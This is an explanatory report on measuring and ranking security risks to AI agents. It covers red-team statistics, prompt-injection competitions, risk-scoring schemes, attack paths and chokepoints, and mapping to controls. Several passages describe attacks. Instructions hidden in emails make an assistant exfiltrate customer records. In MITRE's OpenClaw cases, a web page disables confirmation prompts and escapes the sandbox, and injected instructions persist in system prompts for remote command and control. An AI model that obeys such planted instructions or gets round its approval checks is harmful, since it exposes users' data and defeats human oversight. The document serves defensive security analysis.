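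Removing exact copies of attacks does not remove all the duplicates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, removed exact copies from a large competition's results. A search for similar wording then found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all telling the model that it was inside a simulation. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but one participant had submitted them all, so a simple count would have treated one person's idea as 63 findings.

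Analysts can agree on everything that happened in an attack and still assign different ATLAS techniques. For example, in Microsoft's case study of the image attack, the team got a model past its safety training and recorded the technique as LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). In another case study, the team persuaded a model to help with an automated telephone scam and recorded LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). The team listed almost the same weakness for both, insufficient safety training.

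Either label is defensible, because ATLAS's description of prompt injection includes getting past a model's defences. One analyst may have labelled how the instruction arrived, while another labelled its effect. In a third case, the team recorded "LLM Roleplaying" without an ATLAS identifier, presumably because it found no good match.

Long attacks are harder to label with a single technique. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attacks into 27 strategies and assigned an average of four to each attempt. A red team can reduce disagreement with a written rule, such as labelling the step by which hostile text enters the system and listing other techniques as secondary. Two analysts can test the rule by labelling the same sample independently. Even then, the number of findings under a technique is a poor guide to its importance, because it depends on how the analysts label attacks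 and merge duplicates.

### What a hundred attempts can show

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the same calculation as for the chance that at least one attack becomes public. A success rate of 2% per attempt gives about a 64% chance of at least one success over 50 attempts. At the 12% success rate in the repaired finding, ten emails give about a 72% chance.

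The number of attempts can matter more than the choice of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older method. The newer method sampled 392 responses to each request and was counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the older method sampled only one. Even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

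They also sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and with output randomness set high. The model complied with 83% of the requests at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

A test with no successes also leaves more room for doubt than it seems to. To find the highest rate still compatible with 100 failures at 95% confidence, solve

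(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. The stricter two-sided calculation gives 3.6% for 100 attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports that figure for a test condition with no successes. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

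Retests after a fix need the same caution. Suppose the company adjusts its outgoing-mail filter and the red team sends another 100 emails, of which five succeed, down from 12. The success rate has fallen by more than half, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about one, so the result is compatible with no change. If the new filter setting did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

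To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 12% to 5%, the team would need roughly 250 attempts before the fix and 250 after it. Retesting only the findings with the highest rates can also mislead the team, because some of those rates will have been high by luck and will tend to fall even if nobody fixes anything.

A restriction on the database account is easier to verify than a filter. A tester can log in with an employee's permissions and try to read a forbidden record, and the database should deny access every time, whatever the model does. A filter's retest should include new wordings, because attackers who study a defence can often find a way round it.

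### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts can give badly wrong predictions if a team applies an average rate to targets that differ. If two of 100 harmful requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is 2% per attempt. The formula then predicts that about 64 of the requests will succeed at least once in 50 attempts each, but only two will.

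Real results can resemble this extreme case. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that some harmful behaviours succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. In an American government test of agents, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, a second attempt would have raised the average to about 82%. Presumably some tasks remained hard to attack however often the testers tried. NIST recommends examining results task by task as well as on average, and testing attacks over multiple attempts.

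Differences between targets can reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attack that was less successful on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A company that tested each attack once would have ranked them in the wrong order for a persistent attacker.

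Feng and colleagues deal with this by estimating how success probabilities vary between requests, using a family of curves called the Beta distribution. From 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. When *Depth, Not Breadth* applied the idea to its own data, it had to add a separate group for requests that never succeed, because a Beta distribution does not allow for one. A company should be cautious about projecting far beyond the number of attempts it has made.

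Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, while one whose address the company blocks after three emails will do worse. Sending one wording 100 times mostly measures that wording, so the repaired finding specifies 100 different wordings and a fresh session for each.

### What two public competitions found

The largest public tests of agents come from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make anonymous agents with simulated tools break their stated policies. An automated judge gave the first verdict on each submission, and human experts could review appeals.

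The best comparable study of 2026 is by Dziemian and colleagues, who analysed a later Gray Swan competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The competition covered only indirect prompt injection and was generally a harder test, because an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model judged its answer.

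| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The similar rates in the last row do not show that agents stayed equally vulnerable, because the models, the attacks and the definition of success all changed. Even within the earlier competition, the success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Zou and colleagues report 12.7% because they divide successes by user sessions instead of attempts. On that measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%.

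They then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single query produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the result shows what someone with a stock of proven prompts could do and would be a poor estimate of a beginner's success.

In the later competition, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A company using that model would want to know whether its own assistant resembled one of those 13, which it can't learn from the average rate.

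Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed on the same model they had broken before, although for the Claude and GPT families at least half worked again. A red team should therefore repeat a successful attack several times before recording its success rate.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A company should check whether a later round includes the model it uses. Even if one does, the simulated tools in these competitions can't show what the company's own database account would expose.

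### Why a success rate is not the chance of an attack

The 12% in the repaired finding is the share of the tester's hostile emails that worked. It doesn't measure how many hostile emails the company will receive. A criminal may never think of attacking the assistant, or may send 1,000 emails in an afternoon.

The test conditions also differ from a real attack. Participants in the later Gray Swan competition could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to discover this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and say that the rates do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world.

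That upper bound is not strict. The competition gave each attack only one turn, and a more skilled attacker, or one who could adapt to the agent's responses, might do better. On the other hand, participants faced no consequences for failing, whereas a criminal's failed email may alert the security team, which can then block the sender or switch off the assistant.

Low attack success rates can still matter when an agent reads a lot of outside material. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, 1,000 hostile emails would produce five successful attacks on average. To estimate its risk, the company has to combine the success rate with separate evidence about how many attempts to expect and how much harm each success would do.

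## Ranking techniques by risk and by their place in attack paths

To rank its findings, the company multiplies each success rate by an estimate of how often attackers will try and by what a success would cost:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

This is the usual risk formula with probability split into two parts, which helps because the evidence for each part comes from a different source. ATLAS gives only weak evidence of the number of attempts, since its maturity labels don't measure how often techniques are used. Red teaming measures the probability of success under stated conditions. Only the system's owner can estimate the loss. The red team knows that the assistant's database account can read 40,000 customer records, but it doesn't know how much the company would have to pay under its contracts and regulations for losing them, or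 how many customers would leave. The owner can also search its mail logs for hostile messages, which are better evidence of attempts against this assistant than anything in a public catalogue.

The company has to count attempts consistently. In the repaired finding, an attempt is one email, and 12% of emails succeed. If the company instead estimates how many attackers it will face, and each sends ten emails, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once is about 72%. Multiplying the number of attackers by the rate per email would understate the risk by a factor of six. Losses from repeated successes may not simply add up, because an attacker who has copied the whole database does little further harm by copying it again.

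For most ATLAS techniques, nobody can accurately estimate the number of attempts, but a ranking often needs only a rough comparison of how often attackers try each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an email attack succeeds 12% of the time and costs the company $500,000 when it does, for an expected loss of $60,000 per attempt. A poisoned software tool succeeds 2% of the time and costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $20,000 per attempt. The email attack ranks higher unless attackers try the poisoned tool more than three times as often. The company can probably judge whether they do, even if it doesn't know whether to expect five hostile emails or 50.

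### How ordinal scores mislead

Teams without numerical estimates often score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose one risk scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and another scores 4 and 3. The products are 10 and 12, so the second risk ranks higher. Now suppose the first risk is a 5% chance of losing $10 million and the second is a 50% chance of losing $200,000. The expected losses are $500,000 and $100,000, so the team has ranked the smaller risk first.

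The scores are ordinal, so they rank the levels without measuring the distances between them. Multiplying them only makes sense if a 4 represents twice as much as a 2. Moving from 3 to 5 on the impact scale multiplied the score by less than two, while the loss grew fifty-fold.

With careful definitions, the team could rank risks correctly by adding the levels, provided each level on both scales meant a tenfold increase. A risk scored 1 and 5 would then have the same expected loss as one scored 3 and 3, and both add up to 6, whereas multiplying gives 5 and 9. Even with addition, wide bands hide large differences. If the top impact band starts at $1 million, losses of $1 million and $50 million get the same score.

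A risk matrix can also be inconsistent in practice, giving different priorities to threats with the same likelihood and impact. One example is the matrix for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people control through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram and extend with downloadable packages called skills. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that its community maintains, lists 22 threats and gives 13 of them a likelihood, an impact and a priority. Credential theft by a malicious skill and command execution after a prompt injection both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but the maintainers give the first the highest priority and place the second a level lower. Two other threats, both with high likelihood and medium impact, also have different priorities.

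The maintainers may have had good reasons, but those reasons came from outside the matrix, so a reader can't check them or apply them to a new threat. Ordinal scores are good enough for a first sort that separates obviously serious threats from trivial ones. When threats are close, the team should write down the range of probabilities or dollars that each level stands for and compare the ranges.

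### What composite scores add

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives organisations a shared way to rate the severity of software flaws, from 0 to 10. Analysts consider whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, whether a user has to do something, and how the attack affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS works for some flaws in AI systems, such as a missing check in an agent's web interface. It is poorly suited to prompt injection because it has a field for attack complexity but none for a measured success rate, such as 12%. The basic severity score also doesn't cover how often attackers will try or what the data are worth, so the system's owner has to judge both.

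Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score designed for AI systems. They cite an argument by Hamon and colleagues that ATLAS catalogues threats well but gives no way to weigh them by impact. To fill that gap, they sorted entries from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group gets a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how many incidents it has, and an impact I of up to 5. With the default settings, the next step is

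U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

and the final score is

0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

Here C is the sensitivity of the setting and the people affected, G the level of regulation, T the technical exposure, E the exposure to the public, and R the risk that remains after safeguards. Each is a number between 0 and 1.

CORTEX improves on guesswork because its likelihoods start from counted incidents and teams that use it have to state their assumptions about the deployment. A chatbot for patients gets a higher score than an internal research tool with the same weakness, which seems right.

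Muhammad and colleagues' arithmetic is less convincing. In their main example, a general-purpose assistant, they give all 29 groups the same five context values. These add about 0.44 to every score, so the order depends entirely on L × I, the same ordinal product as before. Six groups tie at 0.756, including prompt injection (5 × 4) and training data poisoning (4 × 5).

Adding the terms instead of multiplying them also gives odd results. A group with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438. No vulnerability of this assistant can score more than 0.770, so none can reach the Critical tier, which starts at 0.85. Muhammad and colleagues' curve flattens towards the top, although they say it makes the most serious combinations escalate disproportionately. Raising L × I from 5 to 10 adds 0.087 to the final score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014.

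They also run simulations to show how uncertain each score is. For prompt injection, 90% of simulated scores fall below 0.771, very close to the original 0.756. The gap is small because the simulations assume that likelihood and impact are never off by more than 10%, but a company's estimate of how many attackers it will meet could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The incident data deserve some caution too. Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one group, but their group counts add up to 624. The highest-scoring group is discriminatory outcomes, which matter a great deal but usually involve no attacker, so a security team would have to remove such groups before using the list.

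### Prevalence, chokepoints and actionability

No organisation can defend against every technique in ATT&CK, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* project ranks them on three criteria rather than by a general risk score. The original formulas are in the Center's *Top Attack Technique Methodology*.

Prevalence measures how often attackers use a technique, with more weight for recent use. Each sighting counts fully for a set number of days, after which its weight falls to a minimum. The Center adds up the weights and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1. Because a few techniques account for most sightings, the Center suggests giving everything in the top tenth a score of 1, so that the remaining techniques don't all end up near zero. As a result, the method no longer distinguishes between techniques within that top tenth.

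For the chokepoint score, analysts count how many techniques tend to come before the technique in question and how many tend to follow it:

chokepoint score = (weight × score for techniques before) + (weight × score for techniques after)

Process Injection, in which attackers run code inside another program, scores high because many techniques lead to it and many follow it. Defacing a website scores low because it is usually the last step in an attack. The Center's analysts counted these links by reading threat reports, and they describe the method as "highly subjective".

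Actionability measures how much a defender can do about a technique. The Center counts the public detection rules (up to 100) and security controls (up to 55) that apply to it, then combines the two counts. Rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, had neither, so they scored zero. The Center reasons that effort spent on them would bring diminishing returns. Ranking techniques this way mixes the size of a risk with the ease of fixing it, though it may be sensible for short-term budgeting. A dangerous new technique can drop down the list because nobody has found a defence, and a manager who sees only the final ranking will not know why it ranks low.

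None of the three criteria measures harm, so until a team adds estimates of its own losses, the method ranks techniques only by how common, connected and treatable they are. Microsoft, which worked on the method, lists a "Damage Impact" measure among possible improvements, along with attack graphs to replace the manual chokepoint analysis.

Some of the inputs exist for AI systems and others don't:

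| Criterion | Evidence used for conventional networks | Evidence available for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1.1 million sightings covering 184 techniques, from April 2019 to July 2021 | Maturity labels, public incidents and the organisation's own logs |
| Chokepoint | Analysts' reading of threat reports | The order of steps in ATLAS case studies and red-team findings |
| Actionability | Public detection rules and two lists of security controls | ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations |

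Prevalence is the largest gap. The Center's contributors recorded their sightings with sensors on customers' networks, and no public collection on that scale exists for attacks on AI agents. Even for conventional attacks, the Center could not tell whether a rise in sightings meant more attacks or better detection. MITRE reports a second round of collection that covered 353 techniques in 198 countries, but wide coverage does not remove the bias. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources of such statistics and found that a third of ATT&CK techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Reliable frequencies for ATLAS techniques will probably not be available soon.

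A chokepoint score is more feasible, because ATLAS case studies already list the steps of each attack in order. Cunningham and Dotter describe an ATLAS Knowledge Graph, which lets users search the catalogue's connections interactively and should make the counting easier. There are only a few dozen case studies, and many are research exercises, so the counts will still reflect what researchers chose to try.

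Actionability is the easiest to calculate but needs the most care, because a count of ATLAS mitigations gives a vague recommendation the same weight as a proven safeguard. It is best left out of the risk ranking and used later, when the team chooses controls.

### From single techniques to attack paths

An attacker usually needs more than one technique. One case study in MITRE's July 2026 file closely resembles the company's assistant. Researchers at Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer service agent modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built, then attacked it. They first found an email inbox that the agent managed. They used prompt injections to learn what data and tools the agent had, wrote a prompt that retrieved private customer records, and had the agent send the records out through its email tool. Microsoft has fixed the reported problem, although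 MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

This sequence is an attack path, and if any step fails, so does the attack. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each measured on the attempts that got through the step before. Take the calendar invitation as a route into the company's assistant, again with invented figures. Suppose 80% of hostile invitations get past the spam filter. The assistant obeys half of those that arrive, and the outgoing-mail filter misses 90% of the resulting messages:

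0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

Only 36% of attempts succeed along the complete attack path, even though the outgoing-mail filter looks almost useless on its own figures.

Multiplying the steps' success rates can give the wrong answer unless each rate is measured on attacks that got past the earlier steps. Suppose the red team measured the middle step by sending invitations straight to the assistant, which obeyed half of them. The filter may block the bluntest instructions, which are also the ones the assistant is most likely to obey. If the assistant always obeys the 20% that the filter blocks, it obeys only 37.5% of the rest, and the path succeeds 27% of the time instead of 36%. Defences can also fail together. For example, an instruction written in an unusual encoding might get past both filters, so measuring each filter separately would make the path look safer than it is. The best check is to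 test some complete paths and compare the results with the product of the steps' rates.

In a 2022 incident documented in ATLAS, the operators of phishing websites altered the logos of the brands they were imitating. The changes fooled the model that identified brands visually, but other parts of the same detection system still flagged the websites. A team that recorded only the model's failure would have overstated the risk.

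The path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the whole. Reducing the outgoing-mail filter's miss rate from 90% to 45% lowers this path's probability as much as reducing the assistant's obedience rate from 50% to 25%. If the attacker has only one path, a team can therefore choose whichever step is easiest to improve.

### Minimum cuts and chokepoints

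Attackers can usually reach the same goal by several paths. Suppose a company maps all the known ways to steal customer records through its AI assistant. An attacker can put hostile instructions in an email or a calendar invitation. An attacker with an employee's password can also log in and ask the assistant for the records, which requires no prompt injection. On every path, the assistant then reads the records through its database account and sends them out by email or in a web request.

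A cut is a set of steps which, if blocked, leaves no route to the harm. The company could block all three entry points, both exits, or the assistant's access to the database. The last option is the minimum cut because it blocks only a single step. If some steps cost more to block than others, the minimum cut is the set with the lowest total cost, and standard network algorithms can find it even on a very large map. The problem gets harder when a step needs both of two earlier ones, such as stealing a password and changing a setting.

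A chokepoint is a cut consisting of one step, so the map shows no route around it. The Center uses the word more loosely, for a technique where many others converge. Process Injection is an example in conventional attacks, but an attacker who finds it blocked may be able to take another route.

A frequent technique therefore need not be a chokepoint, because the attackers who chose it may have had other options. Most attacks on the assistant might begin with a hostile email, but even if the company blocked every such email, attackers could still use the calendar or the stolen password. The figures below, also invented, show how much difference this can make if each successful attacker costs the company $1 million.

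| Route | Attackers per year | Probability of success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hostile emails | 0.5 | 0.72 | $360,000 |
| Stolen employee password | 0.2 | 0.90 | $180,000 |
| One calendar invitation | 0.1 | 0.36 | $36,000 |
| Total | | | $576,000 |

If the company ranks techniques separately, injection by email comes first. Stopping it completely would save $360,000 a year if the attackers then gave up. If they each sent a calendar invitation instead, the expected loss would still be $180,000, so the company would save only half as much.

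Now suppose the company limits the database account to records that the employee asking is entitled to see, and that this reduces the loss from each successful attack to $50,000. The expected loss across all three routes falls to $28,800. The restriction applies where the routes meet, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. It is not strictly a cut, because a thief can still take the records that employee can see, but few controls block a step completely.

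The analysis depends on an accurate map. If the database server also accepts logins from the internet, an attacker can bypass the assistant, and the account is no longer a chokepoint. A test of the whole system can reveal a missing route like that, which a ranking that ignores the map would not show.

A chokepoint is also specific to one harm. In August 2024, Zenity's researchers emailed false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When the user asked for a supplier's details to make a payment, Copilot could present the attacker's account as the trustworthy answer. This attack does not steal records, so restricting a database account or inspecting outgoing mail would not stop it. The company needs a separate map for each harm it wants to prevent, and should start with the harms that would do the most damage.

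### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE applied this kind of analysis to OpenClaw. MITRE's investigation report describes four attacks, all dated between January 25 and February 3.

In the first case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the agent's configuration file and run the agent's skills by typing into its chat window. This gave the researcher full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

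The second attack used the supply chain. Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and published it on ClawdHub, the registry where OpenClaw users share skills. When a user's agent ran the skill, it could execute any code the attacker wanted. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researchers had exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make it look trustworthy, so the figure may not represent 4,000 people.

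For the third, a researcher built a malicious web page. With one click on a link to it, the page connected to the victim's OpenClaw and changed its configuration. An attacker could then turn off the requests for user confirmation, escape from the isolated environment and run commands on the victim's computer. The whole attack took milliseconds. The flaw is listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-25253.

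In the fourth attack, HiddenLayer's researchers also used a web page, but they hid instructions for the agent on it. The instructions imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, and the agent ran a script without asking for approval. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

MITRE combined the steps of all four cases into an attack graph, a diagram of the possible paths between techniques. The common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the team "deduced chokepoint techniques" from this work.

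They are chokepoints in the Center's loose sense, places where many paths meet. Prompt injection does not seem to be one in the strict sense, because in the third attack, as MITRE summarises it, the web page changed the configuration directly. Even if OpenClaw had been immune to prompt injection, a company using it could still have lost control of the computer.

"Likeliest" is also a strong word for this evidence. Researchers carried out all four attacks within ten days on a product that was attracting a lot of attention, and four research cases can't show which techniques criminals prefer. The investigation report recommends using "attack maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood", but the maturity labels do little to separate the techniques. MITRE rates nearly all of them Demonstrated, and only supply-chain compromise and sending data out through the agent's tools are rated Realized.

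Someone counting incidents could easily misread these cases. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* (Oeltjenbruns, April 2026) presents the HiddenLayer case as an attack flow, a machine-readable file of the steps in an attack. The file is a useful start for a team drawing its own map, but it gives the case an "incident date" and the scope "incident", although the attackers were researchers giving a demonstration.

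MITRE reports discovering seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw but doesn't identify them. One is probably AI Agent (AML.T0108), which the ATLAS file dates to January 30, 2026. It covers attackers who use an agent already on the victim's system to receive and carry out their commands, as HiddenLayer did. The techniques are probably unique to OpenClaw only in that MITRE found them there, since the definition of AML.T0108 would fit any agent with similar tools. In March, MITRE added a technique for inflating the reputation of software components, which matches the download count in the second case.

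The investigation report also lists mitigations for each technique:

| Tactic | Technique | Mitigations listed in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Prompts smuggled in through a public application | Guardrails; restricting tool use on untrusted data |
| Initial access | Drive-by compromise through web content | The same, plus limits on the agent's permissions |
| Initial access | Compromised AI software or model | Tool permissions for software; access controls on stored models and data for models |
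| Execution | Prompt injection | Guardrails; restricting tool use on untrusted data |
| Execution | Malicious link | Still under investigation |
| Persistence | Poisoned memory or conversation | Guardrails; logging; memory hardening; separating the agent's components; limits on permissions |
| Privilege escalation | Escape to the host computer | Still under investigation |
| Defence evasion | Modifying the agent's configuration | Still under investigation |
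| Credential access | Taking credentials from tools or configuration | Limits on the permissions of the agent and its tools |
| Collection | Taking data from AI services | Human approval of actions |
| Exfiltration | Sending data out through the agent's tools | Human approval; guardrails; restricting tool use on untrusted data |
| Impact | Destroying data through the agent's tools | The same, plus tool permissions |

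Guardrails appear more often than any other mitigation in this table. MITRE therefore considers them widely applicable, but the table doesn't measure how well any mitigation works.

The agent's configuration is the most awkward entry because MITRE found that changing it was one of the common techniques but had no settled mitigation for it. This gap also weakens other defences that depend on the configuration. MITRE recommends human approval against data theft and data destruction, but in the third attack the attacker could turn off the approval request by editing a setting. An organisation that had installed human approval and tested it under normal conditions would have wrongly believed it was protected.

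OpenClaw's maintainers don't treat the problem as urgent. Their threat model recommends integrity checks on configuration files as a medium-term task, and the threat those checks address is one of nine left out of the risk matrix. The Center's actionability criterion would also lower the technique's rank, since a technique with no listed mitigations gets no points for them. An analysis of attack paths supports a high rank despite the lack of a standard remedy, because one change can disable the controls on several other steps. For a company that runs such an agent, the first measure is probably to store the settings where neither the agent nor a web page can write to them, and then have the red team try to change them.

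## From ranked techniques to controls, and what existing controls already cover

The company now has a ranked list of techniques, but it can't buy a general defence against prompt injection. It has to map each technique to the ATLAS mitigations that address it, then map each mitigation to controls that someone can inspect. MITRE publishes the first mapping. The company has to do the second itself, because the controls depend on how it built its system.

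ATLAS classes the hidden instruction in an email as the Indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). MITRE's OpenClaw report lists two mitigations for prompt injection: guardrails, and restricting tool use on untrusted data. For the company's assistant, the guardrails might be a filter that looks for instructions in incoming text, plus the existing filter on outgoing mail. The restriction on tool use might be a rule in the assistant's software that blocks database queries while the assistant is working on text from outside the company. An auditor can read that rule, find out who maintains it and send a test email to see whether it works.

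This route misses the company's best control, which is limiting the database account to records that the employee may see. In the earlier example, that limit cut the expected loss from $576,000 to $28,800 a year. The route misses it because MITRE listed limits on permissions only under other techniques, such as drive-by compromise and credential theft. The red team's finding fills the gap, because the red team recorded the unrestricted account as the root cause. A team should therefore treat MITRE's links as a starting list, and also ask at each step of the attack path what would limit the harm if the attacker got that far.

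### SAFE-AI and the NIST catalogue

American federal agencies generally choose their controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), links threats to AI systems with the controls in that catalogue. Assessors already know the catalogue, so they can keep most of their procedures and change only the parts that AI affects. *SAFE-AI* adds guidance to three of the seven steps in NIST's Risk Management Framework: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them.

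SAFE-AI takes its vocabulary of threats from ATLAS and covers many of the ATLAS techniques. For each threat or concern, its tables give the relevant controls in four "system elements". Kressel and colleagues consider the four a complete set, so an organisation has to deal with every risk in at least one of them. They match the three layers roughly:

| SAFE-AI element | Contents | Closest layer |
|---|---|---|
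| Environment | Infrastructure, network, computing and storage | Infrastructure |
| AI platform | Application software, AI software and operating system | Application, except for the operating system, which belongs to infrastructure |
| AI model | The model and its algorithms | Model |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning models | Model, because it shapes how the model behaves |

The AI data element does not include the emails the company's assistant reads or the customer database it queries, even though an attacker uses the emails to get in and wants the contents of the database. The company could put the database under environment, as storage, or under platform, as part of the application. It should decide before it starts, or the infrastructure staff and the developers may each assume the others are protecting the database.

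Kressel and colleagues note that the same control often needs different guidance for different elements. Least privilege, for example, means giving each account only the access its work requires. In the environment, it limits who can log in to the servers; in the platform, which records the assistant can read; and for the model, who can replace the model file. A company could manage its server logins strictly and still let the assistant read all 40,000 customer records.

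A company's existing controls can fail to cover a new AI system. SAFE-AI calls the baseline that an organisation's systems share "organizational common controls". For example, the company may already check every employee's permissions at login, but those checks don't limit what an AI assistant reads when it queries a database through its own account. Before a team counts a shared control as existing coverage, it has to confirm that the attack path passes through that control.

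Kressel and colleagues worry that assessors trained on conventional systems will overlook threats specific to AI. The longest part of SAFE-AI, at more than 30 pages, is therefore a set of interview questions and answers for them. A good question about the company's assistant would be whose permissions it uses when it looks up a customer. Interviews take little effort and can reveal that a control is missing. They are weaker evidence that a control works, since the person answering may be describing the design rather than what the developers built.

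SAFE-AI also discusses residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation applies its security measures. The organisation can accept it, transfer it, ignore it or manage it in some other way, such as insurance or contingency planning. Ignoring a documented risk amounts to accepting it. In the example, the residual risk is the $28,800 a year that remains after the company restricts the database account, and a named manager should decide how to handle it.

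Some residual risk is hard to estimate. Kressel and colleagues expect most organisations to acquire their language models from others and to have little or no way of judging the risk of running them. Tuning a model can add to the risk. If the company tunes its model on old customer emails, it has to assume that the model now contains the emails and that someone may be able to extract them with the right prompts. It must then protect the model as strictly as the emails. Emails that the model only reads, without being trained on them, cannot leak this way.

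SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, several months before MITRE began adding its large group of techniques for attacking agents. NIST had not then revised its control catalogue to cover AI, and Kressel and colleagues wrote that NIST had yet to publish guidance for securing AI systems. NIST has since proposed control overlays for AI systems, which are selections of controls from the catalogue, each adapted to one kind of system or use. A team should look for the current versions of those overlays before adopting SAFE-AI's selection.

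### Scoring the controls a company already has

Once the team knows which controls it needs, it has to judge how good its existing ones are. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes calculating this from evidence such as configuration files, scan reports and logs. Two assessors who start with the same control scores and rules must reach the same result.

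An assessor first scores each control from 0 to 3, following written definitions. For a limit on how often outsiders can query a service, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to usage. The full method has 62 controls. The scores are ordinal, like those in a risk matrix.

The next step combines the controls into a strength for each ATLAS mitigation, also from 0 to 3. Mandatory controls are all necessary, so the weakest one sets the limit. Compensating controls are alternatives to one another, so only the strongest one counts:

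strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

If a mitigation has no mandatory controls, or no compensating ones, the missing term counts as 3.

Each technique then has core and optional mitigations. A core mitigation blocks something the attack needs or disrupts its main mechanism, and no other mitigation can make up for its absence. An optional one adds another layer of defence. For attacks that extract a model through its public interface, Huang and colleagues suggest access control and rate limits as core mitigations and monitoring as an optional one. For supply-chain attacks, they suggest locking outside components to specific versions, listing them in a software bill of materials and publishing checksums for each release.

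The result is a feasibility level, which is higher when the attack is easier to carry out:

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least one core mitigation has strength 0 |
| 2 | Every core mitigation is at least 1, and either a core mitigation is at 1 or an optional one is at 0 |
| 1 | Every core mitigation is at least 2, and either a core mitigation is at 2 or an optional one is at 1 |
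| 0 | Every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one is at least 2 |

The program checks the conditions from the top and stops at the first one that holds. The whole table reduces to one line:

feasibility = max(3 − weakest core mitigation, 2 − weakest optional mitigation, 0)

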